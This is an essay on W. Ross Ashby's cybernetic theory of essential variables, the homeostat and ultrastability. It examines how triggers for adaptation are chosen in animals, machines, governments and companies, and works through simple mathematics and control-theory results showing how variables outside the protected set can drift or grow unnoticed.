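# Choosing essential variables, and what happens to the variables left out

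## Ashby's two feedback loops and the variables that trigger the slow one

In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, an essential variable is a quantity that must stay within certain limits if a system is to survive. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used the idea to explain how a brain could be a machine and still learn useful behaviour. He proposed a system with two feedback loops. The first handles everyday disturbances. The second, slower loop acts only when an essential variable nears or passes its limits, and it changes how the first loop works. Systems outside biology can have roughly the same form. For example, a government might revise its policies whenever inflation or unemployment leaves a target range. Such systems respond to a short list of quantities, but people usually care about many more.

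### The fast loop

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, took a kitten in front of a fire as his standard problem. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may dab at it with a paw, sniff at it, stalk it like a mouse, walk almost into it, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat settles where its skin is comfortably warm, backs off when the fire burns fiercer and comes closer when it burns low. Kittens differ so much in their first reactions that the species cannot have fixed this behaviour in advance, so the cat must have learned it.

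A variable here is anything about the animal or its surroundings that an observer can measure, such as skin temperature or distance to the fire. Its limits are values it should not pass. A cat's skin temperature has an upper limit, where burns begin, and a lower limit, where the cat is too cold. Heat from the fire reaches the skin, nerves carry the change to the muscles, the muscles move the body, and the movement alters how much heat reaches the skin. This circle of cause and effect is the fast loop. It runs all the time and handles ordinary disturbances, such as a red-hot coal dropping out of the grate.

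The clumsy kitten also has a feedback loop, but its connections are faulty, so the sight of the fire leads to movements that end in a burn. Any feedback loop can go wrong this way, just as a thermostat with one part reversed will keep heating a bath that is already too hot.

### Essential variables and adaptive behaviour

An animal has many variables, but few matter much to its survival. Ashby compared hair length with blood pressure. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is a trivial change, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Ashby defined a species' essential variables as those closely related to survival and closely linked to one another, so that a marked change in any one leads sooner or later to marked changes in the rest. For example, if a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too, its body cools to room temperature,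 and bacteria multiply in its tissues. This linkage is itself a safeguard, because trouble in one essential variable soon shows in the others.

Ashby proposed to find essential variables by pushing one variable far from its usual value, then leaving the animal alone and watching what happens. The animal gradually returns to normal after a large change in some variables, but with others the deviations grow until the "machine", as Ashby put it, has become something very different. He admitted that the test does not divide variables sharply, and he wanted only to rank them roughly by importance. An animal's species determines its essential variables, whereas an engineer or a government has to choose them.

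Ashby used this definition to define survival and adaptation. An animal survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside the given limits. A form of behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. By that standard, the cat's place by the fire is adaptive, but the kitten's stalking is not. Ashby also applied the standard to houses, windows and car springs, which narrow the range of temperatures and jolts that a human body has to endure. He thought there was no easy answer to whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and he claimed the definition primarily for simpler creatures.

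Given this definition, Ashby regarded the activity of every other variable as important only insofar as it helps keep the essential variables constant. In a good thermostat, for example, the heating responds vigorously to a small change so that the temperature of the bath hardly moves.

### The slow loop

A badly connected fast loop does not correct its own connections. Ashby's example was an aeroplane's automatic pilot, which works the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll. When connected correctly, it responds to a roll to the right by rolling the plane to the left, but with the connections reversed, it makes a small roll larger and continues to do so to the very end. Ashby ruled out help from outside the system, so something within it has to change the connections.

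Ashby added a second, slow loop, which runs from the essential variables to the settings of the fast loop. A setting determines which parts of the fast loop act on which, in what direction and how strongly. As long as the setting stays the same, the system follows one fixed pattern of behaviour. The system switches settings when certain parts jump from one value to another. Ashby called these parts "step-functions" (later "step-mechanisms"), and he called a system ultrastable if it had so many of them that running out of settings was not a concern.

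Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a set of university lecture slides, describes the arrangement as a double feedback in which each loop handles a different kind of disturbance. The fast loop absorbs small, frequent disturbances. The slow loop handles occasional step changes in the conditions themselves, after which the system may need a new setting. This difference in speed has kept the idea in use. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a paper on artificial memories for changing surroundings, treats Ashby's design as a machine with a fast timescale for adjustment within a configuration and a slow one for changes of configuration.

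The values at which the slow loop fires are the critical states. In a living thing they have to lie between the normal range and the lethal limit, because a trigger at the limit itself would fire too late. An inborn mechanism that regulates blood sugar has similar spacing. The adrenal glands respond when glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, and the tissues begin to starve below about 0.06 per cent. Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, which is a fair objection to the whole concept. The spacing answers much of it, because the boundary that the variable crosses is the inner one. But the spacing doesn't help an animal whose temperature passes both boundaries before a new setting can take effect. Ashby accepted that stabilising mechanisms promote survival but do not guarantee it.

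Ashby illustrated the process with a system of two variables, whose state can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. The critical states form a closed line around a region of the sheet. The current setting determines the path the point will take from any position.

1. Under the first setting, the path leads to the edge of the region. The point meets a critical state there, and the setting changes.
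2. Under the second setting, the path from the point's new position leads to the edge again, at another place. The setting changes again.
3. The third setting has a stable resting place, but from where the point now stands the path leads further out. The setting changes once more.
4. Under the fourth setting, the path from the same position runs to a resting place inside the region. The point stops there. It meets no more critical states, so the setting stays as it is.

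Each new setting is in effect a random draw. No part of the mechanism compares settings or predicts what the next one will do, and the fourth lasts only because it doesn't lead to a trigger. The third might have worked well from a different starting point, but the system dropped it because only the path from the present position matters. The system can also make the opposite error and keep an unstable setting. Ashby conceded that a little ingenuity could produce bizarre settings that are unstable but never lead to a critical state.

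### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test this reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the angles of the four magnets stood in for an animal's essential variables. Each unit sent the other three a current roughly proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre. Coils in those units turned the current into a push on their magnets, and the magnets' movements changed the currents that came back. This was the fast loop. Depending on the settings, the magnets either moved to the centre and resisted displacement or moved away from it with increasing speed.

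Four stepping switches, one for each unit, made up the slow loop. Each switch had 25 positions, and each position put different components in the path of an incoming current, which altered the strength and direction of the current's effect. Ashby took the values of these components from a published table of random numbers. Together, the four switches had 390,625 combinations of positions. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed, and the unit's switch stepped from position to position for as long as the magnet stayed that far out.

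Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, later explained more briefly why this works. The switches keep moving while the relay is on and stay where they are when it is off. The whole machine can therefore come to rest only when the magnets are at or near their centres, and it can do so with any combination of switch positions that allows this.

The simplest demonstration used a single unit whose output fed back into itself through its own switch. The operator pushed the magnet aside, and it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection between output and input, so the current that had pulled the magnet back now drove it outwards. The magnet passed the critical angle, and the switch moved on by one position. The new value happened to work, and the magnet came back. The operator reversed the connection again, so that value no longer worked. This time the switch went through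 three positions that failed before the magnet returned to the centre at the fourth. Another push confirmed that it would stay there.

A single unit is an easy case, because any setting with the right sign will steady it. The experiment shows that a trigger and a supply of random settings are enough to restore stability in a real machine, without anyone identifying what had gone wrong. It does not show whether brains work this way, or how long the search takes when many variables must all be right at the same time. Ashby gave three later chapters of his book to systems for which the principle alone is inadequate.

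### Stopping at the first setting that works

Ashby described trial and error as a process in which the organism makes trials only when something irritates it and stops at the first trial that relieves the irritation. Each trial lasts for a while, and the next is no better than the last, "only different". By 1956 he had come to dislike the phrase "trial and error", because the attempts go on and on and the important element is the success at the end. He preferred "hunt and stick".

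Suppose that each new setting has the same probability p of working, regardless of earlier trials. The machine then needs 1/p trials on average to find a working one. That is two trials if half of all settings work, and a hundred if one in a hundred does. The machine keeps any setting that holds the variables away from the critical states, however well it does so. Suppose that one working setting would hold a magnet dead centre and another would leave it hovering at 40 degrees, just inside the trigger. If the two come up equally often, the machine is equally likely to end with either. A much better setting may be one position further along the switch, but the switch will not reach it unless something upsets the present one.

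The setting that the machine keeps also fits only the conditions in which it arose. In another test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, the switches stepped, and a new setting restored stability. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new setting had depended on it.

This crude search appeals to designers because it leaves them little to specify. To make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable, an engineer must get at least a thousand adjustments right. By Ashby's count, an ultrastable system of the same size needs only about six things specified, including which variables are essential and where the critical states lie in relation to those variables' limits. The search settles the rest, in any way that keeps the essential variables in bounds.

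"The rest" can include much that people value. An unprotected variable is a quantity that someone cares about but that does not trigger the slow loop. Specification gaming, a term from artificial intelligence research, means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. What decides which variables can trigger the slow loop? Do the others drift with nothing to correct them, or does the system use them up to hold the essential variables in place?

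## What decides which variables trigger the slow loop

An essential variable must stay within certain limits, and leaving those limits must trigger the slow loop. Either condition can hold without the other, although in a healthy animal they occur together so reliably that they seem like one. A body can have a limit that triggers nothing when it is crossed, and a machine can have a trigger on a quantity that does it no harm. The slow loop cannot correct either mismatch, because no setting it finds adds or removes a trigger.

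The list of triggers therefore has to come from somewhere else. Ashby listed the six things that the genes would have to specify for an egg to grow into an ultrastable animal:

1. The animal and its surroundings together form a system whose present state determines what it does next.
2. The system is active.
3. The species has a definite set of essential variables.
4. The animal has step-functions, the parts that switch settings.
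5. The critical states of the step-functions are all similar.
6. The critical states stand in a suitable relation to the limits of the essential variables.

Higher animals have too few genes to specify every connection in the brain, but they may well have enough for six rules, and one rule can be repeated to cover any number of step-functions. Items 3 and 6 determine which settings count as a success, so the search cannot correct them. If only these two items changed, the same machinery would hold different quantities within limits.

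### Lists that animals inherit

Ashby thought natural selection could have produced such a specification one mutation at a time. An organism without step-functions has one permanent set of reactions. Suppose a mutation gives it a single step-function, which switches when the organism is in distress but no essential variable has yet passed its limit. If the switch changes how the organism and its surroundings affect each other, the organism may survive slightly more often, and the mutation may spread. A second mutation can then add another step-function. This argument supports only the claim that selection could build an ultrastable animal, not that it did, and Ashby admitted that direct evidence of step-functions in living tissue was almost entirely lacking.

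On this account, selection also matches the triggers to the limits. A mutant with a trigger on some harmless quantity would change its behaviour for no benefit, and one with a trigger beyond the lethal limit would die before it switched. This matching happens over generations, while learning happens within one lifetime. Ashby distinguished a species developing the ability to shiver from an animal with that ability starting to shiver in the cold, though people call both adaptation. A cat can learn where to sit by the fire, but in Ashby's scheme selection has already fixed which skin temperatures are too high.

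A creature need not help decide which variables trigger its slow loop, as the single-celled pond animal *Stentor* shows. The biologist H. S. Jennings, whom Ashby quotes at length, directed a cloud of carmine grains at one. At first the animal carried on as normal. Then it bent to one side, briefly reversed the current that was bringing the grains to its mouth, and contracted into its tube. When the grains kept coming, it broke loose and swam away to form a new tube elsewhere. Ashby thought this behavior closely resembled that of an ultrastable system. *Stentor* tried several responses, but it had no part in determining that carmine grains would irritate it.

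An inherited list does not always benefit the animal that has it, because selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Pacific salmon, for example, stop feeding on the way to their spawning grounds and die soon after they breed. Ashby left such cases out of his theory. When he compared his definition of adaptation with a published classification of animal behaviour, he excluded all behaviour that maintains the race rather than the individual.

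### Lists that builders and trainers supply

The homeostat did not evolve, so Ashby chose its essential variables (the angles of its magnets) and the limit of 45 degrees at which its relays close. The limit exists only because he put a trigger there; a magnet at 60 degrees does the machine no damage.

A builder can also trigger the slow loop with one variable to protect another. Di Paolo describes a light-seeking robot whose essential variables were the activity levels of its individual artificial neurons. Whenever a neuron's activity went too high or too low, its connections became free to change. An evolutionary procedure had selected robots that approached lights and kept their internal activity stable. When the experimenter swapped the left and right sensors, the robot became unstable and its connections started to change, and eventually it approached lights again. Distance from the light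 was not one of its essential variables. Presumably the selection procedure had tied stable neurons to success at reaching lights, so the search for stability tended to restore light-seeking too.

Training makes a similar connection while the system is running. Ashby demonstrated this with three homeostat units and himself as the trainer. His rule was that whenever he pushed magnet 1, magnet 2 had to move in the opposite direction. Breaking this rule triggered nothing in the machine itself, because its relays responded only to magnets far from their centres. So whenever magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1, Ashby pushed magnet 3 past its critical angle, and the switches stepped. Magnet 2 moved the wrong way on the first two tests, and he pushed magnet 3 over each time. On the third test magnet 2 moved the right way, so he left magnet 3 alone. The machine gave the required response on the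 next two tests as well.

The rule was arbitrary. Ashby could have required the two magnets to move together and enforced that with the same method. He made one of the machine's existing essential variables depend on something he wanted, rather than adding a new one.

Ashby thought punishment worked on animals in the same way. In his terms, punishment is stimulation strong enough to make step-functions change. If a dog is smacked every time it jumps into a chair, the nervous system settings that produce the jumping do not last, whether or not the dog understands the rule. Reward was harder to fit into the scheme because it seemed to involve special mechanisms that nobody yet understood. Ashby assumed that it was not essentially different from punishment, so his account of it is weaker.

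The trainer needs no intelligence, since an obedient assistant or an apparatus could apply the rule blindly. A sheet of glass served as the trainer for a pike in an aquarium, which hit the glass each time it dashed at the minnows on the other side. But the animal's behaviour must be able to affect the trigger. In an experiment that Ashby cites, Culler and colleagues sounded a tone and shocked a dog's leg regardless of what it did. The tone came to produce general struggling as well as retraction of the leg. They then shocked the dog only if it failed to raise its foot at the tone, and the response soon narrowed to a simple, precise flexion of the leg.

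The rule lasts only as long as that path does. If the trainer leaves, the system keeps its trained setting until something disturbs it. Once the switches start stepping again, a setting that breaks the rule is as acceptable as one that follows it.

### Changing the aim by changing the sensor

Someone can also redirect an ultrastable system by changing its sensor, without touching its triggers or settings. The sensor is whatever produces the slow loop's signal about the world. Ashby discussed this under the heading "the control of aim", using some simple arithmetic.

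He imagined a system with triggers at 0 and 10, which changes its setting whenever the incoming signal goes outside that range. The signal depends on an outside quantity, *a*, which the system can influence. Suppose the sensor sends 5*a* − 20. The signal is between 0 and 10 only when *a* is between 4 and 6, so the system changes settings until it finds one that holds *a* in that range. If *a* rises to 7, the signal is 15, and the setting changes. Now suppose someone alters the sensor so that it sends 5*a* + 5. With *a* still near 5, the signal jumps to about 30, so the system drops the setting that had worked and searches until it finds one that holds *a* between −1 and 1.

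The triggers are at 0 and 10 throughout. A person who saw only the signal would see a disturbance at the changeover and good regulation before and after it. The same arithmetic gives the range for other sensors:

| Signal that the sensor sends | Values of *a* that the system accepts |
|---|---|
| 5*a* − 20 | 4 to 6 |
| 5*a* + 5 | −1 to 1 |
| *a* | 0 to 10 |
| 0.1*a* + 5 | −50 to 50 |
| 5, whatever the value of *a* | any |

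The first two rows are Ashby's examples. The added number moves the range, and the multiplier sets its width, so a sensor that responds weakly to *a* allows *a* to vary widely. In the last row, the sensor does not respond to *a* at all. Its signal stays in the middle of the permitted range, so *a* is an unprotected variable even though the sensor is still attached. If the sensor were stuck at 12 instead, the system would keep changing settings forever, whatever the value of *a*.

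Ashby's more practical example was a mobile machine that moves towards bright places. With a red filter over its light sensor, green light counts as darkness, so the machine goes to red places and avoids green ones. With a green filter, it does the reverse. A device that turns high temperatures into bright light makes the machine move towards heat, and reversing the device makes the machine move towards cold. Ashby concluded that "whatever controls R controls U's goal", where R is the sensor and U the machine. In a government that acts on statistics, the people who define and compile them have this control, including officials with reasons to manipulate them.

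The goal also changes if someone moves the triggers. A system that held a quantity between 0 and 5 will hold it between 15 and 20 if its critical states move there. In either case, a very small change can redirect very complicated behaviour. Ashby suggested that a sex hormone might work this way in a mammal. Its presence or absence would select one of two goals, and the nervous system it acts on would produce the complex behaviour.

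This dependence on the signal also limits what Ashby could explain. An experimenter named Marina cut two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball and reattached them in each other's places, so that the muscle that used to turn the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the two eyes still moved together. Ultrastability can account for this recovery only if the brain receives a signal strong enough to change its settings when the eyes fail to move together. Ashby had to assume that it does, because the usefulness of binocular vision to the monkey would not be enough by itself.

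### Triggers and limits that do not match

Ashby admitted that an ultrastable system fails if its critical states do not match the limits of its essential variables. It may settle on an inappropriate goal, or do nothing while an essential variable comes dangerously close to its limit. He thought some failures in animals might have this cause, but conceded that biologists could not yet say much about where an animal's critical states lie.

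Strychnine is intensely bitter, so an animal that takes a mouthful spits it out. The same animal chews and swallows a poison that has no taste or smell. The trigger is the taste, which is a proxy for the damage the poison would do later, so it protects the animal only against poisons that taste bad.

Ashby's other case was a girl of seven, described by Boyd and Nie, who seemed healthy and normal except that she felt no pain. Before she was a year old, her parents noticed that she didn't cry when she hurt herself. When she was one, X-rays of her crooked arm showed a recent fracture and dislocation. She had not complained, and she showed no sign of pain when the doctors set the bones without an anaesthetic. Three months later she had the same injury at her right elbow. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until she had torn the skin from her hands and knees. At home her mother several times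 smelt burning flesh and found her leaning unconcernedly against the hot stove.

The girl's skin burned at the same temperature as anyone else's, but she lacked the signal that would have made her change what she was doing. A kitten that walks into a fire gets that signal and learns from it. The girl's case alone cannot show where the fault in her nervous system lay, but it clearly shows the difference between a limit, here the temperature at which skin burns, and a trigger, the signal that changes behavior.

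Even a well-placed trigger is useless if the variable reaches it without warning. Ashby imagined a homeostat with a powerful spring that would drag the magnets away from their centres if the machine passed through some arbitrary state. The machine would do nothing to avoid that state, since every signal would be normal until the spring acted. Hunters rely on the same weakness in living things. A stalking cat keeps the scene peaceful for its prey until the last moment, and people who poison vermin make sure the first dose kills.

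Ashby counted these failures in his theory's favour because he wanted to copy the living brain, and a copy that fails where brains fail is a better copy. But engineers and governments want the limits kept, so they have to check each trigger against the harm it should prevent.

### Whether a living system makes its own list

The homeostat's list of essential variables clearly came from outside the machine. Theorists of biology disagree about whether an animal's list comes from outside in the same sense. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, in *Autonomy*, distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns what a system does without outside direction, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns whether it produces and maintains itself. This distinction helps to sort the theorists' positions. The homeostat has some behavioural autonomy, since nobody steers its search, but it makes none of its own parts.

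The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela based their theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, on the fact that living things make their own parts. They defined a living system as a network of processes that produces the components it depends on. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, compare this with a scheme by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which each component of an organism interacts with something the organism takes in from outside. Each interaction leads to the next, and the last re-forms the first component.

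Bich and Arnellos were answering "Life After Ashby" (2010), in which Tom Froese and John Stewart interpreted autopoiesis as an outgrowth of Ashby's framework. On that interpretation, an organism is stable by default and changes only when something outside disturbs it. Bich and Arnellos reply that the two theories are incompatible. In Ashby's framework, the possible states exist before the system moves among them, much as every combination of the homeostat's switch positions existed before the machine ran. A living system, they argue, continually makes and breaks down its own parts, and so generates its own "space of internal and external viability". They add that Maturana's early reference to ultrastability concerned the nervous system, not the whole organism.

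Their reply identifies a real difference in where limits come from. The temperature at which a cell's membrane fails depends on the membrane the cell makes, so nobody assigned that limit to the cell. But the cell doesn't set the limit freely, because chemistry determines when a given membrane fails, and inheritance largely determines which membrane the cell makes. Bich and Arnellos themselves say that an organism's structure is free to vary only "within certain limits, of course".

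Xabier Barandiaran kept Ashby's vocabulary but looked inside the organism for the source of the limits. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (Barandiaran, 2003) defines adaptive autonomy as maintaining essential variables through behaviour that modulates itself. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2014) takes up a definition of an agent as an organisation that regulates its dealings with its environment by "norms established by its own viability conditions". It makes sense to say that a bacterium has failed to move up a sugar gradient, but little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit.

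The 2014 paper also bears on Di Paolo's question of how an essential variable can leave its limits without killing the animal. Di Paolo traced the difficulty to Ashby, who equated adaptation with viability, so that behaviour could only succeed or be fatal. Barandiaran and Egbert look for a description of viability that has degrees, in which an organism can be failing and still recover. They use a model of a minimal metabolism coupled to a mechanism that climbs chemical gradients. Ashby treated the goal of a thermostat or a cat as an equilibrium. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, moves further from this view and argues that in autonomous agents norms take the place of laws, and goals take the place of equilibria.

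Šekrst (2026) defends Ashby. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* argues that networks of fungal threads have a rudimentary form of cognition, and uses Ashby's essential variables to describe what such a network regulates. Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno had objected in 2006 that early cybernetics reduced purpose to outward behaviour and feedback and left out internal norms. Šekrst replies that essential variables are internal norms, because a deviation past the threshold starts a reorganisation from within, whatever the conditions outside. This is a good answer to the charge that Ashby considered only outward behaviour, but it does not settle where the threshold came from. The homeostat's relays are inside the machine, but Ashby decided when they would close. Šekrst defines norms by what they do and deliberately leaves room for several accounts of their origin.

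A similar exchange was about whether the homeostat makes living things look passive. Stefano Franchi argued that Ashby's work leads to a view of organisms as "sleeping" machines under outside control. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* (2013), a commentary on Franchi's article, states its objection in the title. The objection is sound for animals, because an animal that does nothing will starve, while a homeostat with its magnets centred can sit still indefinitely.

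Drawing on Wittgenstein, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo argue that attributing norms to agents with no social life, as several of these writers do, is deeply paradoxical, and that dispositions can explain some living processes better. On their view, a bacterium tends to move towards sugar, and the idea that it ought to do so comes from the people watching it.

Whichever account of norms is right, a bacterium does not choose which conditions would kill it. Self-production helps explain why an organism's triggers usually concern its own survival, since an organism whose triggers did not would soon stop producing itself. A machine's triggers concern whatever its builder had in mind, which need not include the machine's survival. Institutions fit neither description well, because people build them and can change the list of triggers, but an institution may also come to depend on conditions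 that nobody listed.

### What the displacement test would find in a state

In Ashby's displacement test, an observer pushes a variable aside and watches whether it returns to normal. The test might reveal those conditions without consulting anyone, since Ashby wanted it to rely on observation alone, with no prior knowledge of what the animal needs. Nobody can run it properly on a country, because it requires many members of the same species that can start from many different states. But wars, crashes and famines do displace variables, and historians can see what followed.

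Suppose a state's tax revenue collapses. The state stops paying its soldiers, disorder spreads and reduces revenue further, and the government falls. Revenue is therefore essential by the test. Now suppose factories poison the rivers, or the police begin to torture prisoners. The same government may remain in power for decades, in which case neither clean water nor humane treatment is essential to it by the test. The test identifies what the regime needs to persist, which may not include everything its citizens need.

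The test also excludes any harm from which the variable recovers. If a famine kills a tenth of the population and the numbers recover within twenty years, population was not an essential variable by this test, because the deviation was transient, even though the deaths were permanent.

The result also depends on what the observer takes the machine to be. Ashby insisted that stability is a property of a chosen set of variables, not of a physical body as such. His example was a square card balanced on one edge, which is unstable to a push across the edge and, at least in theory, stable to a push along it. Similarly, a country can have a stable regime even when living conditions are unstable, and a revolution can destroy a government but leave most households with much the same food and safety as before. An observer who studies the government will therefore arrive at a different list of variables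 from one who studies the households, and the test does not determine which list to use.

In a rat this choice hardly matters, because pulse, breathing and temperature fail together. A regime's needs are less closely tied to those of its citizens, and institutions affect how close the tie is. An election that removes a government after a recession does much the same thing as Ashby did when he pushed magnet 3. It connects something voters care about to the loss of office, which politicians already respond to. Elections do not make this connection for harms that voters cannot see, or for people who have no vote.

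Ashby's doubt about using survival to judge adaptation applies even more strongly to governments. By that standard, the soldier who killed Archimedes was the better adapted of the two, but Ashby said the standard applied mainly to simple creatures, which states are not. A brutal regime that outlasts a humane one has the same kind of advantage as the soldier, and it would be strange to choose a government's essential variables by survival alone.

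Companies raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *Design for a self-regenerating organization*, Geoghegan and Pangaro apply Ashby's scheme to companies, drawing partly on their own experience at Du Pont and Sun Microsystems. They treat an organisation's "shared truths" as its essential variables. The environment disturbs these truths, employees' actions regulate them, and the organisation's language carries them. People and procedures act as the sensor by interpreting market changes against the company's goals. An error that the company's language cannot express therefore triggers no change. For example, a firm may frame all its plans and investments in terms of lowering the cost per unit of work. If productivity comes to depend on cheaper ways of reducing uncertainty, the firm will do the wrong things, and its employees will lack the language to identify the mistake.

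Geoghegan and Pangaro's application is not as rigorous as Ashby's treatment of machines, though they claim it is. A shared truth has no unit and no lethal value, and the displacement test would have nothing to measure. They are more convincing about individual employees, whose essential variables they take to be social status, identity and a livelihood. These differ from the company's variables: a mature company may shed staff to stay financially viable, and promotions need not reflect what someone contributes to the company's health. Yet the company can change its ways only through what its employees do. A manager may see that the firm is in trouble and still change nothing until it threatens the manager's own job.

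## Why variables outside the set drift

Ashby held that in a living body, other variables matter "only in so far" as they help keep the essential ones constant. This is also true of his machine. If two settings hold the essential variables equally well but one ruins something people value, nothing in the mechanism favours the setting that doesn't.

Whether this does any harm depends on how the neglected variables move when nothing corrects them. Many stay where they are or return to normal unaided. When a variable drifts far, it is usually because repeated changes of setting have moved it, or because the slow loop has kept a setting that makes it grow without a visible effect on the essential variables.

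### A region with open sides

Suppose a system has one variable, x, with limits at −1 and 1. The permitted states form a line segment. Adding a second variable, y, with no limits turns the segment into a strip that extends forever up and down. With three variables, limits on all three enclose a box, but limits on only two leave a tube with open ends. In general, if a system has n variables and k of them have limits, the permitted region is unbounded in the other n − k directions. Gershenson and Fernández (2012), in *Complexity and Information*, call this region the "viability zone" and define it by the upper and lower bounds of the essential variables, so it is unbounded along any variable not chosen as essential.

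The homeostat had a relay on each of its four magnets, so its region had limits on all four angles. If Ashby had disconnected the fourth relay, the fourth magnet would still have exchanged currents with the others, but its angle could no longer have triggered a change of setting. A setting that kept the first three magnets near their centres but sent the fourth to the end of its travel would have lasted as long as one that centred all four.

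Ashby's definition of stability has the same consequence. He called a path stable if it never leaves a chosen region. If x stays near zero while y increases forever, the path never leaves the strip, so it is stable by this definition.

A variable with no limit on one side is free to move that way, but something else must cause the movement. Ashby thought that "the forces of the environment, and even the drift of time" displace essential variables by amounts nobody can put a limit on, and he concluded that an animal needs stabilising mechanisms to survive. The same forces act on the unprotected variables, but the slow loop provides no mechanism to stabilise them.

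### Random changes of setting

Suppose that each change of setting also shifts y by a random amount, up as often as down, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. Some of the shifts cancel, but if they are independent, their variances add. After n changes, the variance of y is therefore nσ², and its typical distance from the starting point is σ√n. That is 10σ after a hundred changes and 100σ after ten thousand. This distance grows slowly but without limit, and a random walk of this kind eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

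The variable y drifts farther when the search for x is harder. If a fraction p of all settings works, each upset takes 1/p changes on average, and m upsets move y by about σ√(m/p). After forty upsets, the typical distance is 20σ if one setting in ten works and about 63σ if only one in a hundred does, even though y played no part in making the search harder.

This result holds only if the shifts accumulate, which happens when each change starts from where the last one ended. A city that buys or sells land in every budget crisis, for example, starts each time with the land it held after the previous crisis. Shifts in a homeostat don't accumulate, because each switch position sets the strength of a connection regardless of its previous strength, so the hundredth draw is no more extreme than the first.

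The result also holds only if y has no tendency to return to its starting value. If y loses a tenth of its displacement between one change and the next, its spread levels off at about 2.3σ. A bias in the shifts makes y drift further. If the shifts average 0.1σ upwards, the accumulated bias equals the random spread after a hundred changes and is ten times the spread after ten thousand.

People show a similar drift when they reach for things. Van Beers and colleagues (2013) had participants reach for a long, thin target, so that an error across its width could cause a miss but an error along its length made no difference. *Roles and interplay of reinforcement-based and error-based processes during reaching and gait* reports that the participants' reaches showed more of a random walk along the length than across the width. Van Beers and colleagues attributed this to small planning errors that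 enter the intended aim on every trial and that people correct only where they matter to the task.

The participants received visual feedback about their errors, so missing information doesn't by itself explain why their aim wandered along the length of the target. *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning* describes a simulation of the same task in which the learner found out only whether it had hit or missed, which is close to what Ashby's slow loop receives. Its aim also wandered along the length of the target. The ends of the target limit the drift in both cases, and people probably also make some corrections along the length, according to *Roles and interplay of reinforcement-based and error-based processes during reaching and gait*.

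### Growth that the essential variables do not show

Random changes move y only while the slow loop keeps firing. A variable can also run away while the slow loop is silent, as in this system of two equations:

dx/dt = −x + cy

dy/dt = 0.1y

Here x is essential, with limits at −1 and 1, and y is unprotected. On its own, x returns to zero, but y pushes on it with strength c. The unprotected variable grows at a rate of 10% per unit of time, so it doubles about every seven units. Initially, x is 0 and y is 0.01.

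If c is 0, y has no effect on x. The solution for y is 0.01e^(0.1t), so by t = 100 y has grown 22,000-fold, to about 220, while x has not moved. The slow loop responds only to x, so it has not changed the setting.

If c is 0.01, y does push on x, but weakly. After a brief initial period, x is very nearly cy/1.1, so it reaches its limit of 1 when y reaches 1.1/c, or 110. This happens at about t = 93. The alarm does come, but by then y is 11,000 times its original size. The same calculation for other strengths of the link gives:

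| Strength of the link, c | Size of y when x reaches its limit | Time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 93 |
| 0.001 | 1,100 | 116 |
| 0 | no limit | never |

Each tenfold weakening of the link delays the alarm by about 23 units of time and lets y grow ten times as large.

The alarm also carries no information about its cause. When x passes its limit, the slow loop starts trying other settings. It may find one that makes y shrink, but it may equally find one in which c is 0, so that x returns to zero while y keeps growing. Or it may find one that pulls x back towards zero ten times as strongly. With c still at 0.01, x would then stay inside its limits until y passed about 1,010. The slow loop stops searching at any of these three settings, but in two of them y keeps growing and affects x less than before.

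In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, a system is *detectable* if any part of its motion that does not affect the measured output dies away by itself. When c is 0, the system is not detectable, because y keeps growing without affecting x.

With any other value of c, y is detectable from x. An engineer who knew the equations and could measure x perfectly could calculate y as (x + dx/dt)/c. At t = 50, with c at 0.01, x is only about 0.013, but the engineer could still tell that y has reached 1.5 and is growing. The slow loop will not fire for another 43 units of time, because it responds only when x crosses a threshold. Detectability means only that x contains information about y, not that a trigger will respond to it. With errors of about 0.05 in the measurement of x, even the engineer would struggle to see the growth much before t = 63.

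Good regulation can hide y even when the link is strong. Suppose c is 1 and the fast loop exactly cancels the push from y, so that x stays at zero. *Output-input stability and minimum-phase nonlinear systems* defines a system's *zero dynamics* as the movement that remains inside it while its output is held at zero, and calls the system "minimum-phase" if its zero dynamics settle down. In this example they do not settle, because y still grows by a tenth of its size per unit of time.

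*Funnel control* (2023), a survey of a method for keeping an output close to its target, states that the hidden motion in a linear system stays bounded if and only if none of its components grows exponentially and those that neither grow nor fade on their own do not make one another grow. The survey's structural assumptions include stable zero dynamics, which *Data-Based Analysis of Relative Degree and Zero Dynamics in Linear Systems* (2026) calls essential for many control methods because they keep the internal states bounded while the output follows its target.

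*When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes what can happen without the engineers' assumption. Under a standard method of control, the output may converge to zero exponentially fast with no guarantee that the rest of the system stays bounded, and in many practical examples engineers can see the internal states "exploding". The assumption is therefore substantial, and a slow loop that measures only x cannot check it.

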